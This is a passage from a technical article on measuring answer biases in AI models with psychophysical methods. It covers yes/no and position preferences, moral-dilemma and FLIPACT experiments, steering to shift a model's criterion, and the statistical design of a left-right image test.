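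P("yes") = g + (1 − g)(1 − exp[−(contrast/a)^b])

Suppose a model says "yes" to 40% of blanks, and b is 2. Its "yes" answers reach 50% when it detects one pattern in six, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. The contrast at that point is about half the contrast at which it detects half the patterns, so its apparent sensitivity nearly doubles. If it said "yes" to more than half of the blanks, its "yes" rate would be above 50% at every contrast, and it would have no threshold.

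This matters for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which came closest to people in overall sensitivity. The same model said "yes" too often in several tests of what a picture contains. A default of "yes" would lower its thresholds and make its answers agree across wordings, so it could have contributed to both results. The missing figures should be easy to recover from the models' answers to a single picture under the 25 wordings, because at zero contrast the noise disappears and every blank is the same gray square.

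### What people see and what they answer when unsure

Psychologists have argued for more than a decade about what a shifted midpoint means in people. If someone calls a level line tilted, the line may look tilted to them, or they may be unsure and prefer that answer.

Morgan, Dillenburger and colleagues (2011), in *Observers can voluntarily shift their psychometric functions without losing sensitivity*, showed that a preference for one answer can easily be mistaken for perception. Three experienced observers, including two of the paper's authors, saw three blurred dots in a row and judged whether the middle one was above or below the line between the others. In some sessions they answered normally. In others they answered correctly when the offset was clear but always gave one chosen answer when they were unsure.

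One observer's midpoint moved from −0.57% to 1.00% of the distance between neighboring dots. The curve's spread, which is larger when the slope is shallower, hardly changed (2.11 and 2.29). The other two observers also moved their midpoints with no significant change in slope.

In a simple model, an observer is unsure whenever the internal signal lies between −k and k, and always says "up" when unsure. The observer then says "up" to every signal above −k, exactly as if the cut-off had moved from 0 to −k, so the curve shifts sideways and keeps its shape. Morgan and colleagues therefore warned that a shifted midpoint alone does not establish a change in perception. They asked for supporting evidence, such as an illusion that readers can see for themselves, and for observers and experimenters who don't know which result to expect.

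*The "undecided" option.* Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics in the nineteenth century, let people say that two weights felt equal, and he discarded his earlier experiments in which they had to choose. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2019), in *The Do's and Don'ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions*, want to bring that option back. In their "indecision model", a person can make three judgments, such as "left", "right" and "center". If the test allows only "left" and "right", a person who judges "center" has to give one of those answers instead.

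Even fair guessing then distorts the curve. If a signal is one unit above the middle and the noise has a spread of one unit, an observer with a single cut-off at the middle is right 84% of the time. An observer who is unsure within one unit of the middle and guesses evenly there is right 74% of the time, although the evidence is just as good. Counting "undecided" answers as half left and half right, as Fechner did, has the same effect.

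When each trial shows one picture, an "undecided" option keeps the slope from being distorted but leaves the midpoint ambiguous, because the range where the observer is unsure may be off-center. In *Shifts of the psychometric function* (2013), a direct reply to Morgan and colleagues, the same two psychologists argued that no analysis of single-picture data can test whether that range is off-center. They proposed showing two stimuli on every trial, using both orders, and allowing three answers: first, second, or undecided.

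The tester then fits a separate curve for each order. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) explain in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* that an off-center unsure zone moves the two curves in opposite directions, while a real difference in how the stimuli look moves the point around which they are symmetrical. Pooling the orders hides this and flattens the curve. The same analysis would suit models that judge pairs of images, since a preference for the first image would also separate the two curves.

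In *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019) kept single pictures and two answers but reversed what the answers meant. People judged whether a nearly horizontal striped patch pointed up or down toward an imagined mark. A clockwise tilt pointed down when the mark was on the right and up when it was on the left.

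If a person sees the patch as tilted, the curve for "clockwise" stays in the same place under both rules, but a preference for the "up" key moves the two curves apart. Suppose the midpoints are 0.6° with the mark on the right and −0.2° with it on the left. Their average, 0.2°, is the shift in what the person sees, and half their difference, 0.4°, is the effect of the key preference.

Of 32 people, 30 had a significant shift in what they saw and 15 had a significant preference for a key. In the first of the two experiments, the perceptual shifts were on average about three times as large as the key preferences. A preference for the conclusion "clockwise", whichever key expresses it, would also have looked like a perceptual shift. The researchers checked for this with another task, which asked whether the patch was aligned with the mark, so that neither answer meant "clockwise". The shifts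 estimated from the two tasks correlated at 0.81, so most of the measured shift was probably perceptual.

Linares and colleagues also tested the indecision model on the 19 sets of answers that showed a preference for a key. A single movable cut-off fitted 18 of them better, after allowing for the indecision model's extra parameters. This counts against an unsure zone in that task, but both groups agree that an ordinary two-answer curve from single pictures can't separate perception from preference.

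The reversal can also be in the wording of the question. *The length of a piece of string* describes an experiment in which people judged which of two stimuli was larger and, in another condition, which was smaller. This method would be easy to use with language models, but none of the model experiments with ducks, rabbits or faint patterns included it.

An "undecided" option is just as easy to add to a prompt, but a model may rarely choose it or, like Qwen in the tests by Song and colleagues, choose it too often. A tester who adds the option therefore needs to check how often the model chooses it on both clear and ambiguous pictures.

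## Approve or oppose: separating the word, its position and the verdict

The two main experiments in this section use text, not images, but they are useful for image tests because they separate causes that the image studies don't. Huang used questions about moral dilemmas to separate preferences for a word, a position and a verdict. Dong and colleagues separated a preference for the word "No" from a cautious threshold for acting, then moved the criterion by changing the models themselves.

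### What one reversed question leaves mixed

Between June and August 2026, Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas. Varying the reasoning settings gave 23 configurations, and the experiment used 1.35 million separate calls. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for a greater benefit, and the other follows the rule. Huang asked "Do you APPROVE" of the first course in one prompt and "Do you OPPOSE" it in another. The prompts were otherwise identical, and both instructed the model to answer only yes or no.

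A consistent model should give opposite answers to these two questions. The contrast measures how far its answers depart from that:

contrast = P("yes" to approve) + P("yes" to oppose) − 1

The label pull for "yes" is 0 if the two answers are opposite, 1 if both are "yes" and −1 if both are "no". Calculating it this way doesn't require an answer key, which moral dilemmas lack.

Suppose a model with no opinion says "yes" to both questions 80% of the time, for a contrast of 0.6. It might favor the word "yes", or it might favor the first option, which is "yes" because the prompt says "yes or no". It might also favor the affirmative verdict, meaning that it tends to reply affirmatively whichever word or letter expresses that reply. Each preference produces "yes" under both questions, so the contrast doesn't show which one is the cause.

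### Crossing the question, the order and the labels

The first step is a 2×2 design, which combines the two questions with two orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". If D₁ is the contrast with "yes" first and D₂ the contrast with "no" first, then

word term = ½(D₁ + D₂)

position term = ½(D₁ − D₂)

As with swapping two images, changing the order of the words reverses a preference for a position but not a preference for a word. The two terms add up to D₁, the contrast in the usual order.

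The word term still mixes the word with the verdict, because "yes" always expresses the affirmative. Huang therefore had the models answer with letters, for example A for yes and B for no. Half of the versions swapped the meanings, so that a preference for A wouldn't look like a preference for the affirmative. Varying the question, the meaning of the letters and their order gives a 2×2×2 design with eight versions. The verdict term is the share of affirmative answers minus the share of negative ones, averaged over all eight.

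The table shows four invented models that have no opinion about a dilemma, so they answer the "approve" and "oppose" questions the same way. The values in the letter columns are averages over the two meanings of the letters.

| Invented model | "Yes", offered "yes or no" | "Yes", offered "no or yes" | Affirmative letter, listed first | Affirmative letter, listed second | Word term | Position term | Verdict term |
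|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors the word "yes" | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Favors the first option | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Favors the affirmative verdict | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Favors the affirmative verdict but avoids the word "yes" | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The model that avoids the word "yes" looks unbiased in every yes/no version, because its two preferences cancel. Only the letters reveal them.

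### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest contrast of the 23 configurations, −0.91. The word contributed −0.70 and position −0.21, so the model favored "no" and whichever option came last. Its verdict term was only +0.04. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a verdict term of +0.42, though it looked nearly unbiased on the contrast (−0.08) and the word term (−0.03).

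These terms convert directly into shares of affirmative answers, where 50% means no lean:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", offered "yes or no" | 5% | 46% |
| "Yes", offered "no or yes" | 26% | 51% |
| Affirmative letter (A or B) | 52% | 71% |

Sonnet 4.5 stopped rejecting both questions once it answered with letters, but it then chose B about 70% of the time. Its exact figures are uncertain because the scoring program could not read many of its answers. The program read 98% of the answers to "oppose" questions when "yes" came first, but only 56% when "no" came first. Only 43% of the planned sets of four yes/no versions were complete. The letter results cover 11 dilemmas.

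The figures for the other configurations are mostly based on 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer two about a vet. With more than a million calls, the result for each dilemma is precise, but the 95% interval for Luna's verdict term is wide, from 0.27 to 0.58, because there are so few dilemmas.

Luna would pass a yes/no test that reversed the question and balanced the order, despite its lean toward the affirmative verdict. "Yes" expresses that verdict in all four versions, so the test measures only the combined effect of the word and the verdict. If the two effects are additive, Luna's word term of −0.03 is the sum of +0.42 for the affirmative verdict and about −0.45 for the word "yes".

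It's also possible that answering in code changes Luna's behavior. With "I do" and "I do not" as labels, each meaning yes in half of the versions, Luna leaned toward "I do" by 0.29, which doesn't suggest a general dislike of affirmative words. The lean toward the affirmative verdict appeared with all five sets of labels that Huang fully crossed, including numerals and Chinese words. The labels mattered more for Claude Sonnet 5. Without reasoning, its verdict term was +0.26 with letters and +0.25 with numerals, but −0.10 with plus and minus signs.

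Luna's results depended on the wording of the question. In a follow-up, Huang rewrote the whole question instead of changing one verb, so that the two versions described opposite courses of action. Luna's verdict term fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters and from +0.38 to +0.07 with numerals, and neither new value was distinguishable from zero. The word term moved from −0.03 to −0.29.

Replacing the words with letters still raised Luna's share of affirmative answers by a little over 20 points under both kinds of question, but its overall lean toward the affirmative depended on how the question was worded. The +0.42 therefore describes Luna's answers to one kind of question and shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of the model. Sonnet 4.5 still preferred "no" after the questions were rewritten, with a contrast of −0.96.

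Reasoning brought Sonnet 4.5's contrast closer to zero, from −0.91 to −0.22. Luna's contrast stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 as the requested effort rose, but its verdict term fell from 0.42 to 0.22. A yes/no test would have missed this improvement. At the low setting, Luna used no reasoning tokens on 60% of its calls, even though reasoning was requested.

### Ratings and free-text answers as checks

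A person may neither approve nor oppose something, so "no" to both questions could be an honest neutral answer. Huang measured the models' positions with two other formats that don't use "yes" and "no".

In one format, the model rated how acceptable each course of action was on a numerical scale. The format's 24 versions varied the range of the scale, which end meant "acceptable", the wording and the course of action. The score, from −1 to 1, is the average rating of the rule-breaking course minus that of the alternative. It varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between versions, depending on the configuration. For the median configuration, chance differences between repeats accounted for about 10% of that variance, so running one version many more times would not have been a substitute for running the other 23.

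In the other format, models stated their decision in their own words, and two other models classified each response. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same response. The decisions also correlated well with the ratings, with a median of 0.87 across the 21 configurations tested.

The models could therefore usually state a position, which counts against neutrality as the explanation for Sonnet 4.5's answers, though not conclusively, because at least one of the free-text prompts told them they had to decide. The letters are stronger evidence because they largely removed the lean toward rejection, even though the questions still asked whether the model approved or opposed.

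The ratings also show when a small contrast is informative. Huang modeled the probability that a model endorses the rule-breaking course as

p = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where σ is the logistic function, θ is the rating score, m is the strength of a preference such as the one for "yes", and s sets how gradually the answers change. The sign is plus when the preferred answer endorses the course and minus when it doesn't. With m and s both at 0.2, the preference changes the probability by 46 percentage points if the model is undecided (θ = 0), but by only 2 points if it is firmly in favor (θ = 1). A set of easy dilemmas would hide the preference, as a set of clear pictures can hide a default.

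GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so its word term of 0.01 is fairly good evidence that it had little preference for either word. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small word term, −0.06, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. The fitted curve suggests that it had a substantial preference for "no", which didn't show in the word term because its opinions on most dilemmas were settled.

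Huang also used the curve for Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict the model's answers on ten new dilemmas. The predicted word term was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49, but predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with a correlation of 0.20.

### A computed scale of evidence

Dong and colleagues built their test, FLIPACT, from practical questions with right answers. A typical question describes a very dry room and asks whether using a humidifier is a wise choice. Each set of four questions combines two tools with two situations. For example, one set pairs a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier with both a very dry room and a dangerously wet one. Each tool is right in only one of the rooms, so knowing what the tools do isn't enough.

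A rule computes the evidence for acting. Let v be the state of the room, with 0 as normal, and let e be the change that the tool produces. The score is the reduction in distance from normal:

ΔU = |v| − |v + e|

A very dry room has v = −2. A humidifier with e = 2 brings it to 0, so ΔU is 2 and the answer is "Yes". An industrial dehumidifier with e = −3 takes it to −5, so ΔU is −3 and the answer is "No". If the tool overshoots and leaves things no better than before, ΔU is 0 and the answer is also "No". Language models estimated what each tool does and how strongly, but the rule determined every answer.

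The main set has 1,880 questions, half with the answer "Yes". For each of 44 open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, the researchers fitted a psychometric function:

P("Yes") = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

The slope, a, measures sensitivity, and τ is the score at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. A positive τ means the model answers "Yes" less often than it should under the rule. Because the scale is the same for every model, τ is easier to compare between models than the criterion c, which depends on each test's mix of examples.

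The researchers could estimate τ well for 21 of the models that ran without reasoning, and it was positive for 18 of them. But the models did not use the scale as its designers intended, because they responded to whether an action helped or harmed and hardly at all to how much. The median share of "Yes" answers was between 13% and 17% for all harmful actions, 40% for overshoots and between 43% and 52% for all helpful actions. In nine of the 21 models, the share of "Yes" answers never reached 50%, so τ comes from extending the fitted curve, and its sign and rank are more trustworthy than its exact value.

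### A cautious threshold or a preference for "No"

A positive τ could mean that a model requires strong evidence before recommending an action, or that it likes to answer "No". The reversed wordings that Dong and colleagues gave to 16 models, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", separate the two. A preference for "No" makes a model look cautious under the original wording and rash under the reversed one, where "No" means that the person should use the tool. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the crossing points under the two wordings, both measured in terms of acting, then

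threshold = ½(τ₁ + τ₂)

preference for "No" = ½(τ₁ − τ₂)

A model with crossing points of 3 and −3 under the two wordings has a neutral threshold and prefers "No" by 3. A model with a crossing point of 2 under both wordings has a cautious threshold and no preference for either word.

Four models, GLM-4-32B and three versions of Qwen3.5, had seemed cautious mostly because they favored "No". Their preferences for "No" were between 3 and 4 units, and their thresholds were within one unit of zero.

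Even when the question's wording is reversed, answering "No" still rejects whatever the question proposes. By the logic of the 2×2×2 design, the measured preference could therefore be for the word "No" or for rejecting the proposal. Neutral labels would separate the two.

### Moving the criterion inside a model

Dong and colleagues also tried to move the criterion directly. They recorded a model's activations while it answered FLIPACT questions and found the direction in which they differed between its own "Yes" and "No" answers. They then added a multiple of that direction to the activations at one layer while the model answered new questions, a technique called steering.

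The first test of steering used When2Call, a benchmark in which a model must decide whether to call an external tool. Steering moved the criterion toward acting in all five models in the main comparison, though by very different amounts. Mistral-Small-24B called the tool on 37% of examples before steering and 55% after, and its criterion c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. For Qwen3.5-27B, steering shifted the criterion no more than random directions of the same strength did.

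The researchers chose steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, so these results don't show that sensitivity stayed the same. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy fell by 3.2 points even though its cut-off moved closer to neutral, so it may have lost some sensitivity.

Distillation was the better test. The researchers trained an ordinary copy of a model to reproduce the answer probabilities of a steered copy, which put the shift into the model's weights. They trained it on half of the FLIPACT questions and tested it on the other half.

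| Model | Slope, before and after | Crossing point, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 → 0.55 | 2.33 → −2.11 | 60% → 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 → 0.73 | 1.88 → 0.86 | 65% → 70% |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 → 0.35 | 2.17 → 0.30 | 59% → 61% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 → 0.42 | 3.47 → 0.19 | 59% → 62% |

The criterion moved toward acting in all four models, and random directions moved it at most a fifth as far. Sensitivity did not change significantly in any model, but that does not show it stayed the same. A stricter test bounded the change in slope at 0.12 in either direction for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, but was inconclusive for the other two models.

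Most of the shift on FLIPACT changed direction when the wording was reversed, so the training had mainly given the models a preference for "Yes". But it also had another effect. On two benchmarks whose answers don't include "Yes", the criterion moved further in the distilled versions of Qwen3-8B and gemma-3-12b than in versions trained only to favor "Yes".

The four distilled models also moved toward acting on all six outside benchmarks. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had been too cautious, but usually fell by up to four points or hardly changed where it had been too ready to act. Mistral-Small-24B lost about ten points on one benchmark because it already acted in nearly every case that called for it, so acting more often could only add false alarms.

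The same was true of steering. On five benchmarks, steering five models toward acting lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of the 25 model-benchmark pairs. When the researchers used 50 labeled examples to choose the direction and strength for each benchmark, only one pair got worse. On benchmarks with a fixed answer word or letter, adding a constant to that answer's score worked about as well and is much simpler than changing a model's activations.

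Training on the correct answers, by contrast, raised the slope in all four models and increased accuracy on the held-out FLIPACT questions by 17 to 24 points. It also moved the crossing point close to zero, so it changed both sensitivity and criterion. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over to the outside benchmarks.

### What image tests would have to show

A text prompt can state that a room is very dry, but a model given a photograph has to detect this from the image. Before applying these results to image tasks, researchers would need to show that a model's evidence about a picture reaches the stage at which it chooses an answer and favours the correct one. Moving a cut-off can't correct a reversed ranking like the one Laubrock found when GPT-5.4-mini judged whether messages were AI-written.

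They would also need to repeat the crossed designs with images, including ambiguous ones, and find similar word, position and verdict terms under more than one wording, since Luna's result shows the risk of relying on a single one. A graded series of images would need a separate check that the model's answers change gradually along it, because the models in FLIPACT treated a seven-step scale almost as if it had two steps.

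For steering, the evidence must include a larger shift than random directions produce, a tight bound on any change in d′, and a similar result when "yes" and "no" swap meanings. The experiment that redirected attention in LLaVA-1.5 is a partial precedent, but it didn't reverse the meaning of "yes".

Any correction would also need testing on kinds of images that weren't used to choose it. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to a model's training data. The model became better at recognizing AI-written newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its judgments of chat messages became inverted.

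## A left-right test designed to detect and correct a default answer

A tester can design the pictures and prompts of a left-right test to distinguish a default answer from poor vision and from a wrong rule. The design below recreates the task that Leonard and colleagues gave GPT-4o, in which the model says whether a cube is to a pictured person's left or right. All the results for this design are invented.

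Newer models still need such tests. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) describes a test in which models sorted real portraits from AI-generated ones. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "AI" 86.9% of the time (c = −1.10), while Llama 4 Maverick leaned heavily toward "real" (c = 1.45). The leading models leaned less. Claude Fable 5 identified every AI portrait but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI, and GPT-5.6 Sol leaned 11.4 points toward "real". People between their 20s and 60s showed almost no lean (c ≈ 0).

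### The pictures

The test starts with 200 scenes that differ in the room, the person, the camera position and the distance to the cube. Scenes that differed only in the cube's color would be nearly identical. Each scene shows the person at eight angles, 45° apart, with the cube once on the left and once on the right at each angle, which makes 16 images per scene and 3,200 in total. A raised camera keeps the person's body from hiding the cube.

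The tester draws eight images and reflects them from left to right to make the other eight. The drawn images show both cube positions at 45°, 90° and 135°, and one position each at 0° and 180°. Reflection also cancels out any asymmetry in the room, such as a window on one side.

However, a reflection reverses the person's facing direction as well as the correct answer, so a person turned by 90° becomes one turned by 270°. To change only the answer, the tester compares a flip pair made of two images of the same scene at the same angle, with the cube on opposite sides.

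Symbols need different treatment because a reflected 6 is a backward 6, not a 9. The tester has to rotate the 6 by 180° on the cube's surface and draw the left-facing and right-facing figures separately.

### The controls

| Control | In this test | What it can reveal or prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal answers at every angle | Cube on the left in half of the images | Prevents the answer key from rewarding a default |
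| Mirrored scenes | A reflection of every image | A lean that follows the person's facing direction |
| Both option orders | "Left or right" and "right or left" | A preference for the first or last option |
| Neutral labels | A and B, each meaning "left" half the time | A preference for the word "left" |
| Reversed question | "Which side of the person is empty?" | A tendency to place the cube on the left, whichever word expresses it |
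| Easy items | Questions about the picture from the camera's view | A failure to see the cube or the person's direction |
| Blank or undecidable items | No picture, no cube, or a cube straight ahead of the person | The default when there is no evidence |

The easy items must test both whether the person faces the left or right edge of the picture and whether they face toward or away from the camera. A model could get left and right correct and still confuse 45° with 135°.

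Undecidable items have no correct answer, so a model's lean toward one option can be measured on them without an answer key. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) uses a similar measure, the margin by which a model prefers its expected answer when it sees no image. When the study replaced the images with a plain gray one, nearly all the cases in which the model had followed the image over its expectation disappeared, which confirms that the images' content had caused them.

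Crossing two questions with two option orders gives four prompts when the model answers in words. Letter answers add eight more, because the meaning of A and B must also vary. Running all 12 prompts on all 3,200 images would take 38,400 calls. *StylisticBias* (2026), a larger study, made about 4.7 million calls per model, using four order and label variants and three random seeds for each image and question. To reduce the number of calls, a study can run the basic question on every image, alternating the option order between scenes, and run the remaining prompts on a random subset of scenes at every angle.

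### Sampling settings

Each call should be a new conversation at temperature 1 and top_p 1, settings that leave the model's answer probabilities unchanged. Lowering the temperature makes repeats agree more often, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns against doing so to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of being right varies evenly from 1/3 to 1 across a set of true/false questions. Its average accuracy is 67% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature 0, because at temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer.

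The effect can be large. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that changing the temperature raised an average F1 score on the object test POPE from 76 to about 84. It also reports scores based on the best of up to 49 responses to each item, each produced with different settings. That method is unsuitable for a two-option test because random guessing would almost always produce at least one correct answer in 49 tries.

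If the interface provides token probabilities, the tester can read the probability of "left" directly and avoid sampling noise. The tester should add the probabilities of different spellings of the same answer, such as "left" and "Left", and check a sample of the results against the model's written answers. In *Believing Is Seeing*, the two methods agreed on about nine in ten conflicts between image and expectation for three LLaVA models. For models that reason before answering, the tester should run repeated trials instead.

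### How many scenes, and how many repeats

Suppose the "left" and "right" items come from separate scenes, with n scenes for each answer and one run of each. The variance of the label pull is then

A1(1 − A1)/n + A2(1 − A2)/n

which is at most 0.5/n. To detect a label pull of δ with 80% power at the 5% level, the test needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5/δ²

For δ = 0.2, n is about 98 scenes per answer. Halving δ to 0.1 raises n to about 392. "80% power" means the test would detect a real pull of size δ four times in five.

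These numbers apply to each angle, and they rise if the test must still have 80% power after a correction for testing eight angles. The simplest correction, dividing the 5% significance level by eight, raises 98 to 160.

Flip pairs also raise the number. A model with a default tends to get one image of a pair right and the other wrong. This negative correlation makes the discrimination score more precise and the label pull less precise. If the model gives the same answer to both images of every pair, detecting a pull of 0.2 can take up to 196 pairs, which is why this test has 200 scenes. (Pairing has the opposite effect when two models answer the same questions. They tend to find the same ones hard, so Miller recommends it for measuring the difference between their scores.)

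Repeats reduce only part of the error. If the tester runs each of n scenes K times, Miller's formula for the variance of an average score is

variance = (V + W/K)/n

where V is the variance between scenes in the model's chance of being right, and W is the average variance between repeats of the same scene. More repeats shrink only W, while more scenes shrink both terms. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The table applies these values to different ways of collecting answers.

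| Scenes | Repeats of each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 29 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 points |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 5.8 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |

A hundred repeats of one scene show precisely how the model answers that scene, but the scene may be unusually easy or hard. Even with unlimited repeats, the standard error would stay at 29 points.

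Related images cause a similar problem. The 16 images of one scene share a room and a person, so they aren't 16 independent observations. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does these calculations.

### Invented results, angle by angle

The invented model answered the basic question once for each image.

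| Angle | A1 ("left" correct) | A2 ("right" correct) | Discrimination score | Label pull | 95% interval for label pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.01 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| 45° | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.84 | −0.04 | −0.09 to 0.01 |
| 90° | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| 135° | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.28 | −0.36 | −0.46 to −0.26 |
| 180° | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.60 | −0.28 | −0.35 to −0.21 |
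| 225° | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.26 | −0.34 | −0.44 to −0.24 |
| 270° | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| 315° | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.84 | −0.06 | −0.11 to −0.01 |
| All angles | 0.745 | 0.736 | 0.48 | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 |

The model's default answer depends on which way the person faces. At 90°, the model answers "left" for 80% of the images and barely distinguishes the two cube positions. When the person faces fully or partly toward the camera, it leans toward "right". These opposite leans cancel in the average, so the overall label pull is almost zero. Combined with the overall accuracy of 74%, this makes the last row look like the result of a model with some skill and no default.

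The lean toward "left" is about the same at 90° and 270°, so it doesn't follow the person's facing direction, as it could under an egocentric or mirror rule. Suppose that at 90° the model says "left" 84% of the time when that option comes first and 76% when it comes second. Position then matters only a little. When asked which side of the person is empty, the model still says "left" 74% of the time, whereas a model that tended to place the cube on the left would mostly say "right". When it answers with a letter instead, it chooses the one that means "left" 54% of the time, so the default is mainly for the word "left".

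If accuracy at 90° is still only 52% with letters as answers, the model's word preference was not lowering its score much. If the model also does well on the easy items, the failure is in working out the person's viewpoint.

To calculate the intervals, the tester draws 200 scenes at random from the original 200, with replacement, keeping all the images from each scene together. The tester recalculates the label pull, repeats this several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Huang resampled whole dilemmas in the same way.

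Testing eight angles also gives eight chances of a false alarm. At 315°, the interval just excludes zero. The model got exactly one image of the pair right in 28 scenes, the "left" image in 8 and the "right" image in 20. If either image were equally likely to be the one the model got right in each of these scenes, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.036.

Whether this result is significant depends on which of two common corrections is used. Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false alarm among the eight tests, raises the p-value to 0.11. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive findings, raises it to 0.048. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) combines the second method with tests that keep each image's results together. Either method is reasonable if the tester chooses it in advance. The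 leans at the five angles from 90° to 270° remain significant under both corrections.

### Averaging over flip pairs

A correction can change either the score or the model's answers. The table shows what several corrections would do to the invented model, assuming that the model has graded evidence with the same spread at every angle and that a reflected image adds no new evidence.

| Correction | What it corrects | "Left" answers at 90° | Accuracy at 90° | Accuracy at 180° | Accuracy, all angles |
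|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 80% | 52% | 80% | 74.1% |
| Average the accuracies of flip pairs | Score | 80% | 52% | 80% | 74.1% |
| Combine each image with its reflection | Answers | 51% | 53% | 84% | 75.2% |
| One cut-off for all angles | Answers | 87% | 51% | 83% | 74.7% |
| A separate cut-off for each angle | Answers | 50% | 53% | 84% | 75.2% |
| Subtract the preference on blank inputs | Answers | 50% | 53% | 66% | 67.8% |

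Averaging the accuracies of flip pairs gives balanced accuracy, which equals ordinary accuracy here because the answer key is already balanced. At 90°, this average hides the default answer, so it can't be used to diagnose it.

Combining the model's scores for an image and its reflection can correct a fixed preference for "left". The tester subtracts the log-odds of "left" for the reflection from the log-odds for the original. This cancels the preference and keeps the evidence, as combining the two orders of a pair of images does. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers, only that reflection reverses them. The method fails if the preference depends on which way the person in the image faces, because reflection then reverses the preference too and the subtraction doubles it.

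No correction helps much at 90°, where the default is strongest, because the model has almost no evidence there for a correction to recover. The largest gain among these angles is at 180°, where the default is weaker but the evidence is better.

### Moving the cut-off on separate data

The tester can replace the 50% probability cut-off for answering "left" with one chosen using scenes that won't appear in the final test. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which GPT-3 called too many texts positive under one prompt. A cut-off of 68% for "positive" would have made it 94% accurate.

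In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) used a similar correction on 12 open language models. They averaged the log-probability of each answer over a separate balanced set and subtracted that average from the answer's score on every test item. About 100 items were enough for stable results. The largest gain in their comparison of methods was on a yes/no reading test, where Llama 3.1 8B rose from 59% to 88%.

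A cut-off often fails outside the conditions in which the tester chose it. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. Transfers succeeded only 10% of the time to another model, 10% to another prompt and 22% to another dataset. Laubrock found that reversing the answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average but changed d′ by only 0.16. Each prompt therefore needs its own cut-off.

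Different angles may also need different cut-offs. For the invented model, the most accurate single cut-off improves accuracy by about half a point. It helps at the angles where the model leans toward "right" but worsens the default at 90°, where the share of "left" answers rises from 80% to 87%. Separate cut-offs avoid this, but only if the tester knows the angle, which may not be possible for ordinary photographs. The calibration items also need equal numbers of each correct answer, because otherwise the most accurate cut-off tends to favor the more common one.

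### Subtracting the preference on blank inputs

Zhao and colleagues proposed estimating a model's preference without labeled data. They replaced the text to be judged with "N/A" and kept the rest of the prompt. In one example, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%, although "N/A" expresses no opinion. They then divided the probability of each answer by its probability on the blank input:

corrected score = p(answer | item) / p(answer | blank)

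With two answers, this amounts to raising the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. (Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting their logarithms.) The method raised the accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-2 by up to 30 percentage points.

The result depends on the choice of blank. On a sentiment test, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the blank, and 79.4% with "the man." as the blank. Zhao and colleagues averaged three blanks for their main results.

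Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to models that accept images. They tried visual noise and all-black or all-white images, but these did not help consistently, and their effect depended on the type of question. Their default method leaves the image out or replaces it with a meaningless placeholder.

An input that seems empty can still contain evidence. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from a task where a model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When both the question and the sentence were "N/A", the model tended to say that they matched, perhaps because they were identical. Similarly, a gray image is good evidence that the answer to "Is there a chair?" is "no". A gray image is a better blank input for a left-right question, though a model might still treat it differently from a real scene that it can't interpret.

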